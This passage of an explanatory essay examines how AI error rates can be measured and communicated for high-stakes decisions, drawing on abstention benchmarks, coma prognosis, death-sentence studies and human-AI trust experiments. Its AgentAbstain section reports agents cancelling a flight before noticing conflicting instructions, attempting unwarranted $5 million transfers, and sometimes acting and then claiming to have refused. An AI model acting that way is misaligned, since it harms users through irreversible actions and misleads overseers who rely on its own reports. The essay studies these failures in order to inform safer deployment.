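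Finally, developers can train a model to reply "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have had little reason to do this, because nine of the ten popular tests in their study give no credit for that reply. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 21 percent of questions correctly and 77 percent incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16 percent correctly and 21 percent incorrectly and declined the rest, so it ranks below o4-mini on accuracy despite making far fewer errors.

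Models are especially likely to guess about obscure people. Kalai and colleagues prove that after the first stage of training, a model's error rate on arbitrary facts such as birthdays is at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. Most suspects and patients are obscure in this sense, so an institution should give the model their records rather than rely on what it has memorised.

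### Calibration and ranking are different properties

A model can be calibrated and still give no sign of which answers are wrong, like Dawid's forecaster who announced 50 percent every evening. If a model instead attached 55 percent confidence to every right answer and 50 percent to every wrong one, it would be badly calibrated, but a cut-off between the two numbers would remove every mistake. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) uses similar examples to argue that researchers should report both calibration and how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

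The Brier score combines the two, and a standard formula separates them again:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Resolution measures how much the share of right answers differs between confidence levels, and uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right overall. Suppose a model is right 60 percent of the time. If it gives every answer 60 percent confidence, its calibration error and resolution are both 0, and its Brier score is 0.24. If it gives half of its answers 90 percent confidence and the other half 30 percent, and both levels are accurate, its calibration error is still 0, but its resolution is 0.09 and its Brier score falls to 0.15. An institution can use the confidence levels to choose which answers to act on only in the second case.

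*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found this difference in practice. Stated confidence, agreement between answers and a signal from inside the model all had an average calibration error of about 4 percentage points, but agreement had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. An institution that compared only calibration errors would have had no reason to prefer agreement.

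A model can also be fairly good at separating its right answers from its wrong ones but poorly calibrated. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), Qwen3 4B, a small open model, had an average AUROC of 0.81 over seven tests but a calibration error of 16 percentage points. Recalibration can correct the calibration error but can't improve the AUROC.

A model that ranks its right answers poorly against its wrong ones must withhold many right answers to reach a low error rate. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong on 25 percent of questions and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut the error rate among the answers it gives to 5 percent, the model has to withhold 52 percent of its right answers. Out of 1,000 answers, it would give only about 380, of which 19 would be wrong. With an AUROC of 0.85, the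 top of the usual range in the studies they reviewed, it would still have to withhold about 28 percent of its right answers. The loss becomes negligible only when the AUROC is above 0.95.

Yona and colleagues suggest that a model should still give its doubtful answers but express the doubt in words. "I am confident" would then mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. This is useful to an operator who can investigate further, but someone must eventually decide whether to act, and a hedged recommendation to kill a person doesn't settle that decision. It also doesn't help with errors that the model repeats, because the model would express confidence in them.

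### Writing the stakes into the question

An institution can tell the model how sure it needs to be to answer, instead of extracting a probability from it. Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target, t, to each question, with instructions that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9.

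If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive if p, the chance of being right, is above the target t and negative if it is below, so answering is worthwhile only when p is above t. At t = 0.9, an answer with a 92 percent chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average, and one with an 88 percent chance loses 0.2. This rule matches the decision theorists' threshold with B = 1 and H = t/(1 − t), and Blackstone's ratio corresponds to a penalty of 10 points for a wrong answer.

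Because the question states the target, developers don't have to guess how cautious every user wants the model to be. An auditor can also vary the target and check whether the error rate among the answers falls as it should. However, like a plain measure of accuracy, the proposal treats all wrong answers alike. An institution that wants a higher penalty for wrongly calling someone a militant than for wrongly calling them a civilian would have to state both penalties.

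The scheme works only if the model can judge how likely its answers are to be right. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with the scoring stated in each question. All four declined more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points they all scored below zero, which is worse than never answering. A negative score at 9 points means that more than one in ten of the answers given was wrong, although the scoring made it worthwhile to answer only when the chance of being right was above 90 percent.

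### How often leading models guess

Since then, at least one leading developer's models have become much more willing to decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a benchmark of difficult factual questions called AA-Omniscience. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that this rate had fallen from 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, with both models at maximum effort and no loss of accuracy.

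The hallucination rate counts wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model didn't get right, including those it declined, so it differs from the share of the model's answers that are wrong. If a model gets 60 percent of questions right, answers half of the rest wrongly and declines the others, its hallucination rate is 50 percent, but 20 of every 80 answers it gives are wrong, which is 25 percent. If it gets 90 percent right and still answers half of the rest wrongly, its hallucination rate is also 50 percent, but only about 5 percent of its answers are wrong. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0, so a low rate doesn't show that a model is useful.

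The benchmark's main index subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which is equivalent to a confidence target of 50 percent. When the benchmark launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, which covers models up to about September 2026, the top score is 44. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 43 there and gets 67 percent of the questions right. This implies that it gets about 24 percent wrong, so about a quarter of the answers it gives are wrong. With a 9-point penalty for each wrong answer, the same answers would score 67 − 9 × 24 = −149 per hundred questions. A model told about that penalty would presumably decline more often, and questions about a file it has been given could be much easier than these. But a leading score on this index is not evidence that a model is reliable enough for a decision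 that requires 90 percent confidence.

### Agents that act before they notice the problem

An agent can do irreversible harm before it gives a final answer. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents recognise when they shouldn't act, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that the agent should carry out the first but decline the second or ask for clarification. In the second task, for example, required information might be missing, a tool might fail, or two records might contradict each other.

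An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. One that always acts scores 0, as does one that always refuses, and one that chooses at random can't expect more than 25 percent. For tasks that change something, the researchers checked whether the agent took the critical action, and they also had another language model judge its final message. They tested 17 models, running each task once per model:

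| | Acted when it should | Declined when it should | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The best score was 59.5 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were nearly tied, but Gemini more often acted when it shouldn't have, and Claude more often refused when it should have acted. Skill at a task didn't come with restraint, since a model that completed the first task in a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to decline the second.

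In one case, the user asked the agent to cancel a flight and book another, but the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before they pointed out the contradiction, which left the user with no flight. An evaluation based only on their final messages might have given them credit for recognising the problem. Three models tried to transfer 5 million dollars when they should have declined, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

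In 2.6 percent of the tasks that agents should have declined, they took the action and then claimed to have refused. This is rare, but especially dangerous for an institution that relies on an agent's own report. In tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, 74 percent of failures came after a tool had returned the information that should have stopped the agent.

Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, with an average score of 28 percent. This is a bad sign for targeting and medicine, where records often disagree. The agents were also no more careful when a task would change something. Among tasks they should have declined, they refused 63 percent of those that would change something and 62 percent of those that only asked for information.

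The environments were artificial, and language models generated the tasks, although three human reviewers each judged at least 94 percent of a sample of 100 pairs to be well designed. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and there seem to be no published AgentAbstain results for them yet. They may well do better, but earlier generations didn't all improve. Newer Claude and Gemini models declined more reliably than their predecessors, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at completing tasks and worse at declining them.

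The same weakness appears on AbstentionBench, a set of 35,000 unanswerable questions that Liu and colleagues cite. Neither larger models nor longer reasoning solved the problem. Liu and colleagues also describe a proposal by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian for a checkpoint before each action. It blocks the action if the instructions are incomplete, a fact is unverified or the agent lacks authority, and then requests clarification, checks further or hands the case to someone else. In the flight case, it would have been enough to bar agents from cancelling a booking until they had confirmed the replacement. An institution can impose such a rule without knowing how confident the model is, as long as it can list the irreversible actions in advance and keep the agent from taking them by another route.

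## Can the error rate be measured when the action destroys the evidence?

An institution measures an error rate by comparing a system's recommendations with what turned out to be true. An irreversible action can make this comparison impossible. When doctors withdraw life support because a test predicts that a comatose patient will never recover, the patient dies, and nobody finds out whether the test was right.

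Statisticians call the general problem selective labels, meaning that the institution sees the outcome that would confirm or refute a recommendation only when it doesn't act. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail until trial never learns whether that defendant would have fled. A self-fulfilling prediction makes the record misleading as well as incomplete, because the action brings about the predicted outcome. The patient's file shows a prediction of a poor outcome followed by a death, so the prediction appears correct. The sample check that officers described for Lavender avoided this problem, because staff reportedly made it before the army gave general approval to act on the list.

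### How a test can record no false positives

Suppose 1,000 patients are in a coma after cardiac arrest, and 300 of them would recover if doctors kept treating them. A test flags 295 patients as having no prospect of recovery, including 15 of those 300. The doctors withdraw treatment from all 295, and they all die.

| | If treatment had continued | What the hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, poor outcome | 280 | 295 |
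| Flagged, recovered | 15 | 0 |
| Not flagged, poor outcome | 420 | 420 |
| Not flagged, recovered | 285 | 285 |
| False positive rate | 15/300 = 5% | 0/285 = 0% |

A larger sample wouldn't help, since it would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. The recorded false positive rate would also be zero if the doctors had tossed a coin for each patient and withdrawn treatment on tails. If they withdrew treatment from only four fifths of the flagged patients, regardless of their prospects, 3 of the 15 would survive to be counted. The recorded rate would then be 3/288, or about 1 percent, a fifth of the true rate.

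Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, call the prediction "transformative" for patients like the 15, whose outcome it changed, and "operative" for patients like the 280, who would have had a poor outcome anyway. They point out that the 280 correct predictions can't be used as evidence either, because nobody can tell which group a dead patient belonged to. The 420 patients whom the test missed are all visible, so the hospital sees every case in which it wrongly held back but none in which it wrongly acted. Adjusting the test to reduce its recorded errors would make it flag more people, and a test that flagged all 1,000 would have no recorded errors.

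The errors can also pass from one test to the next. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a machine-learning system that analyses continuous recordings of brain activity. Researchers hide its predictions from the doctors, who keep using an older test to decide about treatment. If the new system correctly predicts that the 15 patients would recover, the researchers count 15 mistakes because all of them died, whereas they count 15 successes if it repeats the older test's errors. A system trained on such records would learn to repeat those errors.

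### The rule for comatose patients

Doctors have worked on this problem for decades because so many deaths are involved. *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest* (Rajajee, Muehlschlegel and colleagues, 2023) reports that withdrawal of treatment is the most common cause of death after cardiac arrest in the United States and occurs in 40 to 80 percent of comatose survivors.

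The main European rule comes from Nolan, Sandroni and colleagues (2025), in *European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine Guidelines 2025*. It has four steps:

1. Doctors wait at least 72 hours after the heart has restarted. Patients who wake typically do so within three or four days.
2. They rule out anything else that could explain the coma or distort the tests, such as sedatives, muscle relaxants, low body temperature, very low blood pressure or sepsis. Even propofol, a short-acting sedative, usually takes at least 24 hours to clear.
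3. If the patient still can't obey commands, they look for at least two of six unfavourable signs. If they find two, a poor outcome is likely.
4. Otherwise they look for signs of possible recovery. If there are none of these either, the prognosis is indeterminate, and they keep observing the patient.

The six unfavourable signs are:

- no pupil or corneal reflexes in either eye at 72 hours or later
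- no response in the brain's cortex, on either side, when a doctor stimulates a nerve at the wrist
- a flat or nearly flat electroencephalogram (EEG), or one in which bursts of activity interrupt long flat stretches, more than 24 hours after the heart restarted
- a high blood level of neuron-specific enolase (NSE), a protein that damaged nerve cells release
- continuous jerking of the whole body for 30 minutes or more, within the first 72 hours
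- widespread damage on a brain scan

The rule requires two signs because any single test sometimes gives a false alarm. If each sign occurred independently in 5 percent of the patients who would recover, both would occur in only 0.25 percent. But sedatives can weaken reflexes and flatten the EEG at the same time. If 2 percent of the patients who would recover still have enough sedative in their blood to produce both signs, the pair has a false positive rate of at least 2 percent. Two signs are therefore much weaker evidence if doctors skip the second step.

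Other bodies set the rule differently. The American Heart Association's *Part 11* (2025) counts the 72 hours from when the patient is back at normal temperature and off sedatives, so for cooled patients the wait usually ends at least five days after the heart restarted. A table in *A Critical Review on Misleading Evidence in Cardiac Arrest Trials* shows that the German Society of Neurology requires three signs, but calls further treatment "futile" once they are present, whereas the European guideline says only that a poor outcome is likely.

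The 2025 revision kept the two-sign minimum from 2021. Its main change was to look for signs of recovery as well, such as a normal NSE level or a continuous EEG. Under the 2021 version, almost half of patients had an indeterminate prognosis, and 21 percent of those recovered. Favourable signs can also reveal a false alarm. In one study that Nolan and colleagues cite, 104 patients had one unfavourable sign and at least one favourable one, and 33 of them had a good outcome at six months.

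The 2025 version also widens the group of patients it covers, from those whose best response to pain is an abnormal bending of the arm or less to everyone who can't obey commands. Nolan and colleagues cite evidence that this doesn't raise the false positive rate. But the wider group includes more people who would recover, so at the same false positive rate, a larger share of flagged patients would have recovered. With a sensitivity of 40 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent, that share is about 1.2 percent if poor outcomes are twice as common as good ones, and about 2.4 percent if the two are equally common.

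### How low the error rate has to be

Nolan and colleagues say there is no universal agreement on an acceptable false positive rate. In a survey of 640 healthcare providers, 51 percent put it at 0.1 percent for withdrawing treatment from someone who might otherwise recover. The published standards for a predictor are much looser. The last column of the table gives the number of recovering patients a study would need, with no false positives among them, to bring the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval down to the limit:

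| Standard | False positive rate | Upper 95% limit | Recovering patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajajee and colleagues, "reliable" | 3% or less | 10% or less | 36 |
| Rajajee and colleagues, "moderately reliable" | 5% or less | none | none |
| European advisory statement of 2014, most robust predictors | none stated | below 5% | 72 |
| Majority in the survey | 0.1% | none stated | about 3,700, if 0.1% were the limit |

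These intervals are two-sided, so they need somewhat more cases than the one-sided 3/n rule used earlier. Rajajee and colleagues rated only two signs as reliable, an absent pupil reflex and an absent cortical response. They rated the EEG and brain scans as moderately reliable. Given a reliable sign, a doctor may tell the family that a poor outcome is "very likely". With several moderately reliable signs, the doctor should say "likely" and acknowledge substantial uncertainty.

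A study can meet these limits because withdrawing treatment has hidden its errors. Rajajee and colleagues therefore graded each study's risk of this bias. They rated it high where doctors knew the test result and could withdraw treatment freely, moderate where doctors had to wait 72 hours or didn't know the result, and lower in countries that restrict withdrawal. A sign could still count as reliable after one downgrade for bias, so the standard allows some hidden errors.

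In two studies that tested the 2021 European rule, nobody with two unfavourable signs recovered. The 95 percent interval for the false positive rate was 0 to 1.2 percent in a study mostly from central and northern Europe, and 0 to 3.4 percent in one from South Korea. The Korean interval is wider but easier to believe, because doctors in that study withdrew treatment from only 0.9 percent of patients. Its upper limit meets both published standards, but it is 34 times the rate that most of the surveyed providers wanted.

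These rates also depend on who reads the tests. In a large trial, local hospital staff judged the EEGs of 845 patients, and the unfavourable patterns had a specificity of only 93 percent. The false positive rate was therefore 7 percent, too high even for "moderately reliable". A hospital that relies on the published rate needs to check that its own staff read the tests as accurately as the researchers did.

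### A German study of patients who stayed on treatment

*Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) is a study of patients at eight German hospitals who were still comatose three days after a cardiac arrest. It excluded everyone whose doctors had withdrawn treatment in the first four weeks, which left 101 people. A year later, 43 had died and 25 had moderately severe or severe disabilities, so 68 (67.3 percent) had a poor outcome. The other 33 had a good outcome, which ranged from no symptoms to moderate disability.

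The study used four of the six signs, without brain scans or jerking, and set a stricter cut-off for NSE than the European rule does. Its results for patients with two or more unfavourable signs were:

| Signs recorded within | Patients with two or more | Of these, good outcome | All patients with good outcomes | False positive rate | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 15 | 1 | 30 | 3.3% | 17% |
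| 14 days | 16 | 0 | 33 | 0% | 11% |

The exact denominator at 14 days is 33, because everyone with a good outcome had been tested for at least two of the signs by then. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 3/33, or about 9 percent, and the exact one-sided calculation gives 8.7 percent. The two-sided interval in the table reaches 10.6 percent before rounding, so this study alone narrowly misses even the 10 percent limit for a "reliable" predictor. Using the same two-sided interval to show that the rate is below 0.1 percent would take about 110 studies of this size, all without a false positive.

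A family deciding about treatment instead needs to know what share of flagged patients would have recovered. All 16 flagged patients had poor outcomes, but with so few cases the true share who would have recovered could still be as high as 17 percent. The rule also left most patients' prognosis uncertain, since it flagged fewer than a quarter of those who went on to have a poor outcome.

The false positive in the first week was a patient with an unfavourable EEG and no pupil or corneal reflexes, but all of the patient's unfavourable signs had gone by the second week. Repeating the tests also lowered the false positive rate for single signs. If Goetze and colleagues had used each patient's first result within 14 days instead of the last, the rate would have been 18.2 percent instead of 3.0 percent for the reflexes, and 10.0 percent instead of 0 for the EEG.

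Leaving out the 39 patients whose treatment ended early removes the most direct way for a prediction to become self-fulfilling, but it creates a selective labels problem, because nobody knows how those patients would have done with continued treatment. If just two of them had two unfavourable signs and would have recovered, the false positive rate at 14 days would be 2/35, or 5.7 percent.

Goetze and colleagues tried to estimate how likely this was by comparing the 39 with the rest. On every sign, the 39 looked as bad as the patients with poor outcomes or worse. For example, 48 percent of those tested had no cortical response, compared with 7 percent of patients with poor outcomes and none with good ones. A statistical model fitted to the 101 gave 27 of the 30 withdrawn patients with complete data at least a 90 percent probability of a poor outcome. This is good evidence that doctors weren't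 routinely giving up on patients with favourable signs. But a false positive is a patient who has the unfavourable signs and would recover anyway, and comparing signs can't identify such a patient.

The treating doctors also knew the test results throughout, and the study didn't record why patients died or whether doctors limited treatment after the first four weeks. Some of the 43 deaths could therefore still have happened because doctors limited treatment in response to the results.

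### Wrongful death sentences

Executions raise a similar problem, because lawyers and courts rarely keep investigating a case once the prisoner is dead. Despite this, *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (Gross, O'Brien and colleagues, 2014) estimates how many death sentences in the United States are mistaken. Of 7,482 people sentenced to death from 1973 to 2004, the authorities had exonerated 117, or 1.6 percent, by the end of that period. This share underestimates wrongful sentences, because many cases were recent and many prisoners had left death row before anyone could clear them. About 13 percent had been executed, 4 percent had died of other causes, and 36 percent were still in prison but no longer faced execution. Exonerations became much rarer once prisoners no longer faced execution, presumably because their cases then got far less attention.

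Gross and colleagues used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use when patients drop out of a study. It counts each prisoner only for as long as they are on death row. An invented example shows the calculation:

1. Courts sentence 1,000 people to death. In the first ten years, 20 of them, or 2 percent, prove their innocence.
2. At the end of those ten years, 580 others leave death row through execution or a new sentence, so 400 remain.
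3. In the next ten years, 8 of the 400 prove their innocence, which is again 2 percent.
4. The simple share is 28/1,000, or 2.8 percent. The estimate for people who stay on death row for all 20 years is 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or about 4 percent.

With the real data, an estimated 4.1 percent would be exonerated if everyone stayed under threat of execution for 21 years, with a 95 percent interval from 2.8 to 5.2 percent. This is more than two and a half times the simple share.

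The method assumes rather than shows that people who left death row, including those executed, would have been exonerated at the same rate as those who stayed. The true rate among those who left could be lower or higher. Courts and governors may take more care before an execution, so the people executed may be less likely to be innocent. But officials who doubt a prisoner's guilt may also replace a death sentence with life imprisonment, so the people resentenced may be more likely to be innocent. Nearly three times as many people left through a new sentence as through execution. Gross and colleagues therefore consider 4.1 percent a conservative estimate, especially since some innocent prisoners would never prove their case.

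For the same reasons, nobody can work out the number of innocent people executed by multiplying the number of executions by 4.1 percent. Gross and colleagues thought it almost certain that several of the 1,320 people executed since 1977 were innocent, a much weaker claim than their estimate for death sentences.

### What it costs to find the errors

The most direct way to measure the error rate is to study cases in which nobody acts. For coma, this means keeping flagged patients alive. Mertens and colleagues write that the only straightforward way to confirm a credible prediction of a poor outcome is to bring that outcome about, possibly against the patient's interests. In the invented example, finding all 15 errors would mean continuing to treat 280 people who would die later or survive with severe disabilities. Treating only a random tenth of the flagged patients would reduce that number,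 but would have about a one in five chance of finding no errors at all.

Studies from places where doctors don't withdraw treatment avoid part of this objection, because the researchers don't ask anyone to stay on treatment for research. But Rajajee and colleagues note that doctors in East Asia fairly often decide against further treatment, such as a second resuscitation, so predictions can still influence deaths there. For a target list, the same remedy would mean leaving some suspected militants alone and watching them, which puts other people at risk if the suspicion is right.

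Delay is less burdensome, and it prevents some errors as well as revealing them. In three studies that Nolan and colleagues cite, between 22 and 34 percent of the patients who regained consciousness did so 48 hours or more after doctors had stopped sedation, the last of them on day 23. Between 73 and 90 percent of these late wakers had a good outcome. But delay prolongs treatment and uncertainty for families, including those of patients who will never wake. It can also make some signs less sensitive. A table in *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest* gives the EEG's sensitivity as about 30 percent after 24 hours and 10 percent after the first week, although it stayed above 40 percent in the German study. If doctors still withdraw treatment after the delay, the final error rate remains unknown.

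A rule requiring delay has no effect unless doctors follow it. Lopes, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the 2021 European Resuscitation Council-European Society of Intensive Care Medicine*, compared 200 patients treated at a Portuguese hospital before the 2021 guideline with 101 treated afterwards. Doctors measured NSE much more often after the guideline, but the share of withdrawals that came after at least 72 hours did not change significantly. The American Heart Association also says that early withdrawal remains frequent. The low error rates found in studies of the full rule don't apply to patients whose treatment is withdrawn early.

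Researchers can also run a blinded audit, in which they record a test's predictions but hide them from the people who decide. This prevents the new test from causing the deaths that appear to confirm it, and it could work for an AI system that an institution hasn't started to use. It can't remove errors from the older tests, as the example of the 15 patients showed. Nolan and colleagues also consider it unethical to hide results that could help the patient, such as an EEG that could reveal treatable seizures or a scan that could reveal dangerous pressure in the skull. Blood markers such as NSE are easier to hide. A 2013 review found that 64 of 73 studies were at risk of self-fulfilling bias, so researchers have probably used blinding less often than they could.

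The remaining option is to reinvestigate after the action. A pathologist can examine the brain of a patient who died, a court can allow DNA tests after an execution, and an army can establish who was in a building it struck. This interferes least with current cases because nobody has to hold back an action, but it comes too late for the people it clears. It also requires preserved evidence and investigators who are independent of the institution that acted. An autopsy can show how badly the brain was damaged, but doctors can judge whether a person with that damage could have recovered only if they have seen similar patients whose treatment continued.

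## Do decision-makers adjust to a stated error rate?

A well-measured error rate helps an institution only if the people who receive it decide differently because of it. The EU AI Act's requirement that providers state a system's accuracy in the instructions depends on this effect. Experimenters can test whether the effect occurs by giving two groups the same recommendations and telling only one group how often such recommendations are right.

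### The same advice with and without the rate

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, ran such an experiment with 377 people in the United States. Each participant looked at 160 photographs of faces, half of which showed people over 21. For each one, they reported the probability that the person was over 21, then saw an AI system's recommendation, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could change their answer. More accurate probabilities gave them a better chance of a $6 bonus.

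In the instructions, 188 participants read that the AI was right about 76 percent of the time, which was better than most people but worse than the best. Each message also included a reminder that the AI correctly classified about 83 percent of people over 21 and about 70 percent of people under 21. The other 189 learned nothing about its accuracy.

At the end, participants estimated how often the AI had been right. The informed group's estimates were off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the uninformed group, although the average estimates were almost the same, at 68 and 67 percent. The informed group also estimated the accuracy of "Over 21" recommendations more closely. But the two groups changed their answers in much the same way, and their final accuracy did not differ significantly. If any probability above 50 percent is counted as a judgement of "over 21", participants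 across both groups were right 62 percent of the time before the recommendation and 66 percent afterwards. The AI was right 76 percent of the time and did better than the final answers of 91 percent of participants.

The informed group may have had little to learn, since the uninformed group's average guess was only 9 points too low. But the way people changed their answers suggests that most of them weren't using the rates at all.

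### What Bayes' rule recommends

Suppose a participant thinks there is a 45 percent chance that someone is over 21, and the AI recommends "Over 21". The AI makes this recommendation for 83 percent of people over 21 and 30 percent of people under 21, so the likelihood ratio is 83/30, or 2.77. The participant's odds should therefore rise from 45/55, or 0.82, to 2.26, which is a probability of 69 percent. Participants who started between 40 and 50 percent moved only about 8 points, to roughly 53 percent.

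The table makes the same comparison for other starting points. The reported beliefs combine both groups, and the top and bottom rows are averages for people who started at 10 percent or less and at 90 percent or more:

| Belief before | Recommendation | Bayes' rule | Reported belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 7% | 32% |
| About 45% | Over 21 | 69% | About 53% |
| About 55% | Under 21 | 23% | About 47% |
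| 97.6% | Under 21 | 91% | 78% |

People who were unsure adjusted their beliefs too little in response to the recommendation. Those who were nearly certain adjusted too much, except when the recommendation agreed with them. In that case they hardly adjusted, which was roughly correct because they were already close to certain.

The calculation assumes that the AI's errors are independent of the participant's. Both judged the same photograph, so the exact answer depends on how often the AI errs on similar faces, which can't be worked out from the stated rates. This could explain some of the difference in the middle rows, but not why people who reported a probability of 0 then raised it. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a probability of 0, though some of these people may have meant only "very unlikely".

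Economists often describe such departures from Bayes' rule by adding two exponents, b and c:

odds after = (likelihood ratio)^b × (odds before)^c

If both exponents are 1, this is Bayes' rule. If c is below 1, the person gives too little weight to what they knew beforehand, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. In the earlier example, where 8 percent of the people examined are militants, someone who ignores the base rate entirely will put the probability that a flagged man is a militant at 90 percent instead of 44 percent.

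Kovach and colleagues use "automation neglect" for cases where b, the weight a person gives the AI's recommendation, is smaller than c, the weight they give their own information. They call the opposite "automation bias", a narrower meaning than usual. Their best estimates were 0.51 for b and 0.78 for c, so participants underweighted both, but the AI's recommendation more. The estimates also show that participants leaned slightly towards "over 21".

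This formula fits badly when people are nearly certain. For someone who starts at 2.5 percent, it predicts about 10 percent after an "Over 21" recommendation, but people reported 32 percent. A simpler rule that Kovach and colleagues tested fits better. It predicts that after an "Over 21" recommendation, people who start below 68 percent move about two fifths of the way towards 68 percent, and people above it do not move. Someone at 2.5 percent would therefore move to 29 percent, and someone at 45 percent to 54 percent, close to what people reported. After an "Under 21" recommendation, the rule predicts that people who start above 41 percent move about two fifths of the way towards 41 percent.

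The AI's error rate doesn't appear in this rule, which may be why stating it made so little difference. A stated error rate could still have an indirect effect, because participants who thought the AI was more accurate moved their answers further. The rule also describes participants only on average. The exponents fit about a third of them better, and 8.5 percent never changed an answer.

If operators with a decision threshold of 90.9 percent behaved like this, the system's agreement could never bring them up to it, because no recommendation would raise a belief beyond 68 percent. The system's disagreement could stop them from acting, since it would lower even complete certainty to about 76 percent. But when someone only has to choose the likelier answer, a change in belief from 45 to 53 percent reverses the decision.

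### When a stated rate changes behaviour

Earlier experiments found a clearer effect. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 people to predict whether speed daters would want to see their date again. Participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. Everyone saw the same model predictions, but the researchers told some people nothing about the model's accuracy and others that it was 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent. People who were told 90 or 95 percent followed the model more often. Those told 60 or 70 percent behaved much like those told nothing.

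After 20 predictions, participants learned how many they and the model had got right. The model's score was 80 percent for everyone. From then on, the stated accuracy mattered much less, explaining 1.4 percent of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer, down from about 6 percent.

In a follow-up with 757 people, the model got either 11 or all 20 of its first 20 predictions right. Among people who saw the perfect score, those told that the model was 90 percent accurate still followed it more than those told it was 60 percent accurate, but this difference disappeared among people who saw the poor score. That was reasonable, because a model that is right 90 percent of the time would get 11 or fewer of 20 predictions right less than once in 10,000 tries. In a third experiment, which used a wider gap in stated accuracy (50 versus 90 percent), the stated figure still had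 some influence after the poor score.

But 20 predictions are usually weak evidence. A score of 16 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy of 58 to 92 percent, while the stated figures came from tests on 500 people. Participants had some reason to prefer the recent score, since a model can do worse in use than in testing, but they may have relied on it too much.

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, gave 1,224 people a similar task and added a confidence score to every prediction. In one group, the model got 11 of the first 20 predictions right. Before they saw that result, people in this group switched to the model's answer 5.5 percentage points more often when its stated accuracy was 90 percent rather than 60 percent. This 30-point difference in stated accuracy raised their average belief that a prediction was right by only 2.7 points. High confidence scores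 raised that belief by 7.2 points but had no reliable effect on how often people switched.

This weakens the case for the third position, which depends on operators acting on information about the particular case. However, each participant saw either only scores above 0.8 or only scores between 0.5 and 0.8, so the comparison doesn't show whether one person would treat a doubtful case differently from a sure one on the same list.

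Another possibility is that people don't know how to interpret a percentage. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, tested this with 281 people, who each decided whether to approve ten loan applications. One group saw only the AI's recommendations, and another also saw that the AI was 75 percent accurate. A third group saw the same figure with an analogy, for example that the AI was about as reliable as five-day weather forecasts or French train timetables.

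Neither the percentage nor the analogies changed how much people relied on the AI. The two groups without analogies made the right decision 54 and 55 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the group with analogies. People who knew the subject of their analogy found it more useful, but they didn't make better decisions. One participant wrote that they had no experience of how punctual French trains are, and another said that weather forecasts were usually wrong. Gaole He and colleagues think the problem is that people overestimated their own skill. In a small pilot without AI, participants were right 43 percent of the time, while the AI was right on seven of the ten applications in the main experiment.

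These findings may be explained by a stated rate mattering mainly when it differs a lot from what people would have assumed. The uninformed participants in the face experiment guessed 67 percent. Stated rates of 60, 70, 75 and 76 percent, all fairly close to that guess, had little effect, while rates of 90 and 95 percent, well above it, made people follow the model more. This explanation is only a plausible guess because the tasks were so different. If it is right, the 90 percent that officers reported for Lavender is high enough to make people follow a system more often.

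### How accurate the system is when the person disagrees

Even people who take a stated error rate seriously can misapply it. The rate is an average over all cases, but an operator has to choose between their own answer and the system's only when the two differ, and the system can be much less accurate in those cases.

In the face experiment, the AI and the participant disagreed in 37.5 percent of cases, and exactly one of them was right each time. Across all cases, the AI was right 14.5 percentage points more often than the participant. So the AI must have been right in disagreements that made up 26 percent of all cases, and the participant in those that made up the other 11.5 percent. The AI's accuracy in disagreements was therefore 69 percent, not 76.

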